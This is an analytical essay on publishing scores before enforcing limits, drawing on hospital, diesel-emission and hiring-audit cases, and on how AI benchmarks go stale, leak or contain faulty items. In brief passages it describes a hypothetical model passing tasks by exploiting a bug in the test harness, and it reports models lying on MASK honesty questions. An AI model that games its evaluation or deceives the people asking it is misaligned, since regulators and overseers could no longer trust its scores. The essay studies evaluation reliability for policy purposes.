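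The finding that payment had little effect also has limits. GAO had only two years of results after the programme began, and it tracked median scores, which can hide considerable changes among the worst hospitals. In 2015, 52 per cent of hospitals gained or lost less than $50,000, so we can infer little from the result about the effect of a ban or a heavy fine. GAO's interviews with 20 officials at eight hospitals, which were not a representative sample, suggested that the programme had reinforced existing work and helped to justify hiring more staff for it.

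Those officials also complained that Medicare's figures were old. The published results described care from months or years earlier, so hospitals collected their own data or bought it from private firms to find out how they were doing. They could do this for process measures and patient surveys, but not for death rates, which depend partly on what happens to patients after they leave. Charitably, the delay may also explain the 70 per cent weight, since the officials who chose it may not have seen how far the process scores had risen.

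### Antibiotics within four hours

One measure that Medicare published was the share of pneumonia patients who received their first antibiotic within four hours of reaching the hospital. The main evidence for it came from Houck and colleagues (2004), who studied the records of 13,771 older Medicare patients who had not taken antibiotics before they arrived. Of those who received the drug within four hours, 11.6 per cent died within 30 days of admission, compared with 12.7 per cent of the others. The study did not assign patients to early or late treatment, so part of the gap could reflect which patients were easy to diagnose.

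The score was flawed because Medicare calculated it from patients whose final diagnosis was pneumonia, while emergency doctors had to act before there was a final diagnosis. A breathless patient with an unclear X-ray may have pneumonia or heart failure. If the doctor waited for another test and the patient turned out to have pneumonia, the hospital's score suffered. If the doctor gave antibiotics at once and the patient turned out to have heart failure, Medicare left the patient out of the calculation, so the needless treatment did not affect the score. Metersky and colleagues (2006) reviewed the charts of 86 Medicare patients with pneumonia and judged that 22 per cent had arrived in a condition that could reasonably have delayed the diagnosis.

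Kanwar and colleagues (2007) compared 518 patients admitted to a hospital with a diagnosis of pneumonia in 2003 and 2005. The share who received antibiotics within four hours rose from 53.8 to 65.8 per cent, which would have looked like progress on a public website. But the share who turned out to have pneumonia fell from 75.9 to 58.9 per cent. Welker and colleagues (2008) compared 548 patients from periods with an eight-hour and a four-hour target. Under the four-hour target, the odds that a patient met standard criteria for pneumonia were 39 per cent lower, while the average wait for the first dose barely changed, from 167 minutes to 158.

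Each study is a before-and-after comparison with a few hundred patients. Professional guidelines were recommending the four-hour limit around the time hospitals' scores became public, so we can't tell from either study how much of the overdiagnosis came from publication. But the results are consistent with each other and with what one would expect from the definition.

Medicare lengthened the window to six hours, let hospitals exclude patients whose diagnosis had been uncertain, and later retired the measure. The two pneumonia measures that GAO charts for the payment programme cover blood cultures and the choice of antibiotic, not timing. So the years between publication and payment did some good here, because doctors found the fault before Medicare tied national bonuses and penalties to the measure.

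Researchers found the fault by going back to patients' charts and checking whether the people who got antibiotics had pneumonia in the first place. The published scores had not revealed it, since they went up, as a regulator would have hoped. Some of the harm to patients also seems to have occurred while Medicare still paid only for reporting. Publishing a score can evidently change what doctors do even without a penalty, so a reporting period can itself cause harm.

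### European cars: monitoring before limits

The European Union's old test for diesel car emissions was known to be flawed before the waiting period began. The Euro 6 standard allows a diesel car to emit 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides (NOx), a group of lung-damaging gases, per kilometre. Authorities used to check this only in a laboratory. On the road, the first Euro 6 diesels typically emitted three to seven times the limit (Giechaskiel, Clairotte and colleagues, *Framework for the assessment of PEMS (Portable Emissions Measurement Systems) uncertainty*, 2018). The laboratory's driving pattern was artificial, and some cars had "defeat devices", which weakened the emission controls outside test conditions. After American regulators accused it in September 2015, Volkswagen admitted putting such devices in 11 million vehicles (European Court of Auditors, *The EU's response to the "dieselgate"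 scandal*, 2019).

The replacement was a drive of 90 to 120 minutes on public roads, split about equally between town, country and motorway, with portable instruments measuring the exhaust. European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/427* (2016) introduced it in March 2016 and expressed the limit as

on-road limit = conformity factor × laboratory limit

The entry for the conformity factor read "tbd". A second regulation supplied the numbers in April 2016, but they did not apply until 1 September 2017. From April 2016 until that date, manufacturers had to run the road test and publish the results on a free public website, but no result could stop a car from going on sale.

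DieselNet's *EU*, a reference page on the road test, gives the factors that followed. The table converts them into milligrams for a diesel car.

| Stage | Applied to new models from | Conformity factor | Limit for NOx (mg/km) | Allowance for instrument error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | April 2016 | None | None | None |
| Temporary factor | 1 September 2017 | 2.1 | 168 | Not set separately |
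| Final factor as adopted in 2016 | 1 January 2020 (planned) | 1.5 | 120 | 0.5, or 40 mg/km |
| Final factor as revised in 2018 | 1 January 2020 | 1.43 | 114 | 0.43, or 34 mg/km |
| Euro 6e revision | Later stage, adopted in August 2022 | 1.10 | 88 | 0.10, or 8 mg/km |

The temporary factor let a car emit 88 mg/km more than the laboratory limit. If the 40 mg/km in the original final factor was a fair allowance for instrument error, the other 48 mg/km had nothing to do with measurement. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/646* (2016) explains the two steps as a way for manufacturers to adapt gradually. It is sensible to keep the two allowances separate because they should shrink for different reasons. Better instruments justify a smaller margin for error, while the extra time for engineers should expire.

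The margin covered only the extra error of portable instruments compared with a laboratory's, not differences caused by the route, the weather or how the car was driven. The main problem was drift, because an analyser's zero point can shift over a two-hour trip until it registers a little NOx where there is none. A laboratory avoids most of this by collecting the exhaust in a bag and measuring it once, straight after calibration. The Commission's first estimate of the margin, based on four vehicles in 2015, was 0.3. The regulation set it at 0.5, a cautious figure that would also cover large engines and severe drift.

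The monitoring phase helped to improve that figure. For the 2017 review, Giechaskiel and colleagues had data from instrument makers, technical institutes and the car industry, as well as 415 road tests from nine member states, of which 227 were usable for studying drift. They estimated instrument errors other than drift at about 10 mg/km. Drift added about 10 mg/km more if it built up steadily during the trip, for a total margin of 0.24. It could add 25 mg/km if all the permitted drift appeared at the start, for a total margin of 0.43. The Commission chose the higher margin, and the final factor fell from 1.5 to 1.43 before it had applied to any new model.

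Monitoring also let regulators try two ways of processing data from the same drive. One averaged emissions over moving windows of the trip, and the other sorted the data by engine power. If only one method accepted the trip as complete and normal driving, the tester had to drive again. If the methods still disagreed, the rules required records from both trips so that experts could examine the difference. A later revision replaced both with one simpler method. Testers also recorded cold-start emissions at first without counting them in the result.

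Road results from the monitoring phase came too late to inform the cut-off. National representatives voted on the factors of 2.1 and 1.5 in October 2015, about six months before monitoring began. The European Court of Auditors reports that the EU adopted a temporary limit of 168 mg/km instead of the 128 mg/km first proposed.

The monitoring-phase results would have been informative, because they differed widely between manufacturers. *How carmakers performed in the first wave of real world tests* (2018), an investigation by Greenpeace's newsroom, Unearthed, collected the results that manufacturers had reported for diesels approved during that phase. BMW's and Mercedes-Benz's cars averaged below 80 mg/km in every test. None of Renault Group's 14 families of new diesels would have passed the test that applied from September 2017, because 12 exceeded 168 mg/km on average and the other two exceeded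 it in town. A Fiat Tipo averaged 561 mg/km. Greenpeace campaigns against pollution from cars, but these were the manufacturers' own numbers, and several companies stressed in reply that the cars had met the rules in force when they were approved.

This spread shows that the limit was technically achievable and that many manufacturers hadn't achieved it. Ford pointed out that engines take a long time to develop and that it had designed the Fiesta for the earlier rules. Kia's results are harder to explain by long development times. In April 2017 it measured up to 255.5 mg/km from one version of its Stinger. In early September, just as the limit took effect, it measured up to 47.2 mg/km from another version with different emission controls. The published record was also incomplete, since the Volkswagen Group's brands gave no separate figures for driving in town.

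The auditors credit the road test with a significant reduction in NOx from diesel cars, and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, reports that models approved under the test emit substantially less than earlier ones. But these cars had to meet a binding limit, and manufacturers had known since late 2015 that it was coming. The reduction is therefore good evidence that a realistic test with a binding limit works, but it doesn't show what sixteen months of publication alone would have achieved. Meanwhile, the high-emitting cars from the monitoring phase went on sale legally, and the auditors expect that city air may take many years to improve because so many highly polluting cars are already on the road.

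In December 2018 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission lacked the power to introduce the factors through implementing rules and should have used the ordinary legislative procedure. The court didn't decide whether the factors were technically necessary. The Commission then asked the legislature to reinstate them. In 2020 the European Parliament voted to end the allowance they gave by September 2022, but the Council, which represents national governments, thought the instruments were still too inaccurate for that.

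### New York City: published audits with no pass mark

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers automated tools that employers use for hiring and promotion. An employer that uses one must have an independent auditor check it every year for racial and gender bias, publish the audit report, and tell applicants about the tool. Employers can face civil penalties for failing to do these things, but no audit result in itself violates the law.

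AI Audits USA, a website about such audits, explains how auditors calculate the impact ratio, the main figure in the reports. They divide each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If a tool passes 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. Auditors commonly compare the ratio with 0.80, an old rule of thumb in American employment practice for spotting possible discrimination. An employer whose tool scores 0.75 may post the report and keep using the tool.

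*Null Compliance* (2024) found few published audits or notices, although this is formally a reporting period without an end and should have produced a large public record by now. A team of 155 student investigators searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers as an applicant might. They found 18 audit reports (under 5 per cent of employers) and 13 of the required notices to applicants (just over 3 per cent).

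The 95 per cent of these employers that posted no audit were not necessarily all breaking the law. Some presumably used no such software. Others may have used it but decided that the law didn't cover it, since the law gives employers a great deal of discretion over that decision. Someone who finds no audit on an employer's website can't tell which of these explanations is true, and the "null" in the paper's title refers to this ambiguity. The missing audits are also unlikely to be random, because an employer with an embarrassing ratio has more reason to decide that the law doesn't apply to it. The average of the posted ratios would therefore probably make the industry look better than it is.

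Enforcement did little to fill the gap. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the New York State Comptroller examined how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The audit, published in December 2025, called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 instances of possible non-compliance. Those instances were unproven, but the difference is too large for a few borderline cases to explain.

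The auditors also criticised how the department handled complaints. According to a Comptroller's newsletter reprinted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular difficulty when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post an audit. Applicants often don't know that software has screened them, so they have little basis for a complaint. The auditors made 13 recommendations, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), and the department has promised to look for violations more actively.

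This evidence doesn't show whether the published audits made any tool fairer. With so few reports, and no way of knowing how many are missing, researchers can't establish how biased the tools were at the start or whether they have changed since.

### What publication can do and what it needs

New York's record differs from the other two because New York let employers decide whether they had anything to report and then hardly checked. Medicare, by contrast, paid hospitals to report, and a European car maker couldn't get a new model approved without a road test. If an AI rule let developers decide whether a model was capable enough to need testing, its register might well look like New York's, with the models of most interest missing.

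When nearly all scores are reported, publishing them can provide a baseline. GAO needed scores going back to 2005 to say that trends hadn't shifted in 2012. Unearthed could count how many of Renault's diesels would have failed a limit that didn't yet apply to them. For Larch's rule, a register would show whether a cut-off of 120 would stop two models or twenty. The European case suggests waiting for that information before setting the cut-off, although developers have less reason to prepare if the regulator leaves the number open. Car manufacturers could at least design for 168 mg/km because they knew that limit was coming.

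Publishing scores can also build up the data experts need to improve a measure, if somebody decides in advance what to record. Nearly half of the European road tests could not be used to study drift. The antibiotic measure needed even more detailed records, because its fault was visible only in patients' charts. The AI equivalent of a chart is the full log of what a model did during a test. Nobody could tell from a register containing only the figure of 123 that Larch had completed ten of its tasks by exploiting a bug in the harness.

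These cases give much weaker support to the hope that publishing scores will make the measured thing better or safer. Hospitals' process scores rose during the reporting years, but nobody has separated the possible causes. Car emissions fell while a limit was in place, and New York has too few scores to show a trend. The antibiotic measure is a warning that scores and care can move in opposite directions. Publishing scores for a year does not validate a measure either. Medicare's process measures had been public for much longer when they entered the payment formula, and they still had almost no room left for improvement.

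AI also changes faster than hospitals do, which limits what can carry over from one to the other. A hospital keeps most of its staff and equipment from January to December, so a year of scores still describes it when the penalties start. Medicare assumes this stability when it pools three years of data to calculate death rates. Frontier developers have been doubling their computing power about every six months. xAI's two cut-offs lasted just over ten months, which is less than the year for which Medicare has to publish a measure.

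AI evaluators can gather data faster than hospitals, which have to wait for patients to fall ill. A laboratory can repeat a test on the same model within days, so a regulator could settle questions about reliability in far less than a year. Checking the scores against what happens outside the test takes longer, and the developer may have replaced the model by the time the results arrive.

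## Whether a test still measures what the rule cares about

A regulator choosing a test for a rule would want to know how its makers had checked it, and often they have done very little. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 that introduced benchmarks for language models. Just over half (53.4 per cent) offered any evidence of construct validity, which means that a test measures the abstract quality it is meant to measure, such as reasoning or harmlessness. That count was fairly generous, since it included authors who merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. Only 16 per cent of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models' results.

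Some of the weaknesses would matter a great deal for a gate. Of the articles that defined what they measured, 47.8 per cent used a contested definition, a common problem for alignment benchmarks. A minimum score for "harmlessness" would in practice enforce the test makers' definition. About 39 per cent of the benchmarks took at least some of their questions from easily available sources. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam designed to be taken without calculators, which uses numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score doesn't predict how well it handles larger numbers. Fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks.

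The review covers published research up to 2024, not the private tests that developers run for dangerous abilities, and a benchmark can be valid even if its makers never showed that it was. Outsiders can also do some of the validation later. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies standard checks to 56 benchmarks for convergent validity (whether a test agrees with other tests of the same thing) and discriminant validity (whether it differs from tests of other things). These checks need scores from many models on many tests, which a public register could supply.

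### A trial with novices

Several tests can agree with each other and still fail to predict harm. Finding out whether they predict it requires watching people use the models. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) did this between June and August 2025 for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, 39 four-hour sessions in a real biology laboratory. Together, the tasks modelled the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to have leading language models as well as the internet, and 76 to have the internet alone.

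Leading models were already beating experts on written tests of biological knowledge, protocol design and troubleshooting, and the researchers chose models based on their results on such tests. In the laboratory, 4 of the 77 people with access to the models (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 people without access (6.6 per cent).

The transcripts and surveys suggest some reasons for the gap. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often gave wrong sequences and reagents when people asked for help assembling DNA. A novice may not notice such a mistake or know what to ask next, whereas experts wrote the technical questions in the written tests. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, presumably because some laboratory skills are easier to copy from a video than from text. People who used the models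 more didn't do better at growing cells, the only task with enough successes for that comparison.

The trial had only nine successes, too few to establish that the models made no difference. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 and 40.4 per cent. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that access to models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. These results make a very large effect unlikely, but they are quite compatible with a modest one.

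A capability trigger based on the written tests would probably have restricted these models, although they gave novices at most modest help. That would have been a false alarm if the rule's writers were worried about novices. The trial provides little evidence about the risk from trained biologists, who can spot a wrong sequence and ask a better question.

The trial also provides little evidence about later models. Participants used systems such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and they got GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 only in the last few weeks of the trial. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, partly because newer biology tools make fewer errors in the sequence work that the novices failed at. The trial still shows that a high score on written questions isn't enough to establish how much a model helps someone at a laboratory bench. The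 gap between written scores and practical help may have narrowed since, and nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models.

### Saturation

A test that was valid when legislators chose it may not stay valid. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* is the corrected edition of a very difficult mathematics test from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of the original 50 problems, each after several weeks of research. When Epoch launched the set on 11 July 2025, the best score was about 5 per cent, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). Epoch once suggested on its website that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades.

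The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* reports that by January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had solved 15 of the 48 unpublished problems, or 31 per cent, up from a previous best of 19 per cent. On the corrected set that Epoch released in June 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0 per cent and Claude Fable 5 scored 90.2 per cent. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent, and Epoch declared the test saturated. That score corresponds to solving 40 of the 41 unpublished problems left in the set, and Claude Fable 5's corresponds to solving 37. The difference of three problems is very little evidence for ranking one model above the other.

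Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, express a test's validity as the sum of what its items contribute. In their model, the contribution of one item is

φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

where θ is the item's difficulty, c is the ability of the leading models, and z, between 0 and 1, is how far developers or models already know the item or can predict it. The function φ is largest when θ equals c. An item that every leading model solves contributes almost nothing, and neither does one that no model can solve. As c rises, more of the items become too easy and the random error in the scores grows.

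This is true of a test that ranks the best models, but a gate is meant to show which side of a cut-off a model falls on. The items that matter are therefore those near the cut-off rather than those near the frontier. If completing 120 intrusion tasks really marks the point where a model becomes dangerous, Larch's rule works just as well when the best models complete 198. Saturation causes trouble if the regulator learns that the danger begins at a higher level than it had thought, because there is no room left to raise the cut-off. It also causes trouble if the rule needs to separate a model that requires some safeguards from one that requires many. At a safety floor, near-perfect scores may mean that every model behaves well or that the test has become too easy, and it is impossible to tell which from the scores alone.

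A saturated test also gives little information about how well AI systems can solve harder problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) tested five AI systems on 68 problems that mathematicians hadn't solved as of August 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 3 per cent and the other four scored zero.

### Leaked items

A model that has seen a test's answers in its training data will score higher than its ability warrants. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in August 2024, has 500 programming problems from public software projects, where the real solutions are also public. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported that every leading model it tested, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks.

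In one problem, the hidden checks required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description never explicitly mentioned. GPT-5.2 inferred the requirement by recalling from release notes that a later version of the software had introduced the parameter. A capable model without that memory would probably have failed.

Test questions that leak into training data raise a model's scores. The higher scores can set off a capability trigger falsely or let an unsafe model pass a safety floor. For example, a model that has memorised the right refusals may still answer the same requests when they are reworded. Leaks can happen without any intent to cheat, because developers collect training data from much of the public internet.

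One way to check is to use a held-out test, whose items the developer never sees. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 unpublished problems in the original Tier 4, while Epoch AI withholds the other 20. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares GPT-5.4 Pro's results on the two groups. The model solved 25 per cent of the problems OpenAI could see and 55 per cent of those it couldn't, the opposite of what a leak would produce. On the easier tiers, the model solved 52 per cent of the problems OpenAI could see and 42 per cent of the others. However, Epoch AI withheld so few Tier 4 problems that only a large leak would have been detectable there.

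### Faults that surface late

According to Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), FrontierMath's makers originally estimated that 7 per cent of its problems contained errors. In October 2025 they knew of uncorrected errors in 2 per cent and allowed for 10 per cent to be safe. Seven months later, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected edition of June 2026 addressed errors in 42 per cent.

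Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 problems in Tier 4 and removed another 7. A model can't reliably get credit for a problem with a wrong answer key, so the maximum score on the original test may have been not much more than 60 per cent. A regulator with a capability trigger set at 70 per cent might never have acted, however able the models became. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* includes a small example from January 2026, in which five versions of OpenAI's models solved a problem correctly but lost the credit because of a fault in Epoch's grader.

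OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified concentrated on 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4 per cent had serious faults. Those roughly 82 problems make up 16 per cent of the whole test, and the true share could be higher because OpenAI didn't audit the rest. Some problems failed any solution that didn't use a function name missing from the description. In others, the description covered one bug but the checks covered three. These faults had survived a 2024 selection process in which three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems.

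OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation later in 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated review, with a researcher making the final judgment, identified 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers identified 249. Over eight months, the share of tasks that leading models passed had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken and the best model failed only about 20 per cent, at least a tenth of the tasks must be broken ones that it passed.

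Some of SWE-bench Pro's checks are too strict, which lowers scores, and others are too lax, which raises scores by letting incomplete work pass. A regulator therefore couldn't correct for these faults by moving the cut-off a few points.

### The same score from a more capable system

A test can go out of date even if all its items stay secret and correct, because a score means something different once a model has tools or can act on its own. Suppose Larch and a successor both complete 110 of the 200 intrusion tasks. Larch stops after each task and waits for a person to decide what to do next. Its successor can choose a target, string the tasks together and keep going overnight. Both models are below the cut-off of 120, but the successor could be much more dangerous to a company's network.

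In the biology trial, novices had to recognise bad advice and carry out every step by hand. Hong and colleagues say their estimate may not hold if developers add friendlier interfaces or connect the models to tools that automate laboratory work. A model could then give people far more help without scoring any higher on a written test.

Changes in how models reach their answers also matter. Jay Pantone, a mathematician at Marquette University, wrote the last Tier 4 problem that AI solved. According to 量子位, he told reporters that earlier systems had looked for numerical short cuts, while Astra's solution was quite close to his own. A correct answer earns the same point whether the model used a short cut or a proof, but a proof is probably better evidence of what else the model can do.

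### How much changes during a grace period

METR measures progress by the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) and *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) give about four months. Over a twelve-month reporting period, task length would grow eightfold with a four-month doubling time (three doublings) and about seventeenfold with an 89-day one (4.1 doublings). The table applies the same arithmetic to some of the grace periods from the last two sections.

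| Length | A grace period of about this length | Growth if doubling takes four months | Growth if doubling takes 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | California's SB 53, from signing to effect | 1.7 times | 2 times |
| 6 months | China's generative AI standard | 2.8 times | 4 times |
| 12 months | The EU AI Act's year without fines for general-purpose models | 8 times | 17 times |
| 16 months | The European road test for cars | 16 times | 44 times |

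If the best model could complete a two-hour task when reporting began, its successor a year later could complete a 16-hour task, or two working days' work, at the slower rate and a task of about 34 hours at the faster rate. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, so the recent pace is uncertain. The tasks also come largely from software work, and a model that can handle tasks eight times as long isn't necessarily eight times as dangerous. Even so, a cut-off chosen for a model that assists with an afternoon's work may not suit one that can work alone for days.

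The useful lives of the tests are not much longer than the grace periods.

| Test | Start | What ended or interrupted its use | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Released August 2024 | OpenAI's audit, February 2026 | 18 months |
| SWE-bench Pro | Recommended by OpenAI in February 2026 | OpenAI's retraction, later in 2026 | Less than 8 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, original set | Released July 2025 | Epoch's corrected set, June 2026 | 11 months |
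| FrontierMath Tier 4, corrected set | Released June 2026 | Saturation, September 2026 | 3 months |

Larch's test was three months old when the model took it. After a year of reporting, it would be fifteen months old at the first penalty. At that age, Tier 4 had already saturated and SWE-bench Verified was three months away from its audit. Both are famous tests in mathematics and programming, where developers compete hardest. Tests of rarer abilities may last longer, but they may also contain just as many faults that nobody has looked for.

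Suppose a regulator had adopted Tier 4 in July 2025 for a capability trigger at 50 per cent, with only reporting required for the first year. In the first six months, no model would have come close to the trigger. In May 2026 Epoch would have announced that about a third of the problems had fatal errors, and in June it would have replaced the set. Enforcement would have begun in July with a month-old version of the test, and by September all three models that 量子位 lists for the new set would have scored far above the trigger. The regulator would have had almost none of the scores near 50 per cent that it needed to judge whether the trigger was in the right place for the new version.

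### Why late faults also favour publishing first

The same history could also support a grace period. If a rule had based fines on SWE-bench Verified starting in August 2024, it would have judged developers for eighteen months on a test with at least 82 seriously faulty problems, while people believed experts had removed them. A regulator who trusted FrontierMath's original error estimate would have been wrong by a factor of six. Regulators can withdraw a published score much more easily than they can compensate a company for a year of lost sales.

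Published scores also helped to expose the problem. The best result on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, and this slowdown led OpenAI to ask whether the remaining failures were due to limits in the models or flaws in the test. But engineers found the answer by reading the problems and the models' attempts, so another year of scores without an audit might have added little.

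Audits are also getting easier. OpenAI reports that newer models can examine problems and grading code more deeply than was previously possible without excessive cost. Epoch used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to flag suspicious problems before mathematicians checked them one by one, and it released the corrected set a month after its first public notice. This favours a reporting period of a few months that starts with an audit over a longer one that only collects scores. One audit at the start won't be enough, because some faults will probably stay hidden until a model is good enough to solve a problem and get a different answer from the official one.

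OpenAI is a less comfortable choice of auditor because its own models compete on the tests it audited. FrontierMath's independent review began after OpenAI had found more errors than expected. OpenAI deserves some credit for publicly withdrawing its own recommendation of SWE-bench Pro. But under a gate, a developer whose model had just been banned would have a strong reason to look only for errors that had raised its score.

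### Refreshing the items

A regulator can replace test items as they leak or become too easy. Esposito and Zhang recommend a protected, continually renewed pool of items. The items would stay secret to keep them out of training data, but the procedures would be public so that outsiders could see who writes the items and how they are checked. Esposito and Zhang expect the cost of new items to rise ever more steeply as models improve, because fewer people will be able to write problems at the right level. They also expect private producers to spend too little on validity, since most of the benefit goes to others, so they propose public funding.

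The cost of writing new test items may rise less steeply for a gate than for a leaderboard. If the danger lies at a fixed level of ability, new items have to be about as hard as the old ones near the cut-off, and experts who could write such items in 2025 can still write them in 2027. The cost rises as the most capable models improve only if the cut-off is raised too.

Each new item also needs validation, as SWE-bench Pro showed. *FrontierMath Erdős* avoids part of this work because models submit proofs in Lean, a language that lets software check every step, so nobody has to supply an answer key that might be wrong. Someone still has to translate each problem into Lean correctly, and Epoch AI acknowledges that its translations may contain errors and is looking for more experts to review them. Very few of the abilities that worry legislators can be tested with anything like a proof checker,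 though breaking into a practice network comes closer than most.

### Linking old and new versions

When a test changes, the old cut-off doesn't automatically apply to the new version. Linking means running the same models on both versions, or keeping some items in common, in order to translate scores from one to the other. Suppose the regulator writes a harder version of Larch's test and gives both versions to ten models. On the old version they complete 100 tasks on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of how far the scores spread) of 30. On the new one they average 54, with a standard deviation of 24. The simplest method puts the new cut-off at the same distance from the average, measured in standard deviations:

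new cut-off = 54 + (24 ÷ 30) × (120 − 100) = 70

Without such a comparison, nobody can tell how much of the jump in Tier 4 scores from early to mid-2026 came from better models rather than better problems. Epoch did something similar on a small scale in January 2026, when it fixed one faulty problem, gave the new wording to every model that had scored above 10 per cent, and adjusted their results. A regulator would need continued access to old models to do the same, so the rule should require developers to keep them available for testing.

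Linking carries the old test's mistakes forward along with its cut-off. If leaked answers had raised the ten models' scores on the old version, an old score of 120 would represent less ability than the rule's writers intended, and the new cut-off of 70 would be too low. The regulator could reduce this problem by using only items it has good reason to think never leaked.

A scale can also cover too many abilities. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single number. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scores 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164. On the software benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. A rule about hacking that used the overall score might restrict the wrong model first.

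### Tying the cut-off to an outcome

A rule can also define its limit by a model's effects outside the test. In biology, the limit might be doubling a novice's odds of completing a set of laboratory tasks. Test scores would then be a cheap way to estimate whether a model had reached that limit, and regulators could change the cut-off score when new trials showed that the estimate had become inaccurate. They could also replace a saturated or leaked test without debating again how much danger to accept.

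Such trials are slow and expensive. Hong and colleagues began theirs in June 2025 and published it in February 2026, after newer models had replaced the ones they tested. If the internet-only group succeeded at the same rate as theirs, a trial would need more than 300 people per group, about four times as many as they had, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Recording how far each person gets would help, since differences appeared in the intermediate steps that did not appear in the final results.

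A regulator could include several models with different test scores in one trial, measure how much each helped, and set the cut-off at the score where the help became unacceptable. It wouldn't then need to run a trial for every model. Linking would keep that cut-off usable as the test items changed, until a new trial showed that models with the same score gave more help than before.

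## Measurement error at the cut-off

Even a valid test can place a model on the wrong side of a cut-off, either by chance or because of how evaluators ran it. According to xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), the model lied on 49 per cent of the questions in MASK, an honesty benchmark, when it reasoned before answering. The limit xAI then had for MASK was 50 per cent, so Grok 4.1 passed by about ten questions out of 1,000. Another thousand questions of the same kind might well have put it over the limit.

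### Chance error in a percentage

The standard error is the usual measure of how far chance moves a percentage:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the measured rate and n is the number of questions. The standard error is the typical distance between the measured rate and the true rate, which is the rate the model would show over an unlimited number of similar questions. For Grok 4.1, with p at 0.49 and n at 1,000, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points. A 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 3.1 points, either side of the score, from 45.9 to 52.1 per cent. A model with a true rate of exactly 50 per cent would score 49 or lower about a quarter of the time.

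A regulator might want to be 95 per cent confident that a model is under the limit of 50 per cent. It would worry only about the measured score being too low, so it would add 1.645 standard errors to the score and check that the total was below the limit. On 1,000 questions, the highest score that passes is about 47.4 per cent.

The number of questions therefore matters, and MASK has question sets of different sizes. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) introduced it to measure honesty separately from accuracy. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) reports more than 1,500 items, while Scale AI, which helped to create the benchmark, describes a private set of 500. xAI's 2025 model cards refer to 1,000 questions, presumably the public ones. The table applies the formula to the results in those cards, including the *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025).

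| Model and mode | Dishonesty rate | 95% interval | Confidently below 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 43% | 39.9 to 46.1% | Yes |
| Grok 4.1, without reasoning | 46% | 42.9 to 49.1% | Yes |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | 47% | 43.9 to 50.1% | Yes, narrowly |
| Grok 4.1, with reasoning | 49% | 45.9 to 52.1% | No |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 63% | 60.0 to 66.0% | No, confidently above |
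| Grok Code Fast 1 | 71.9% | 69.1 to 74.7% | No, confidently above |

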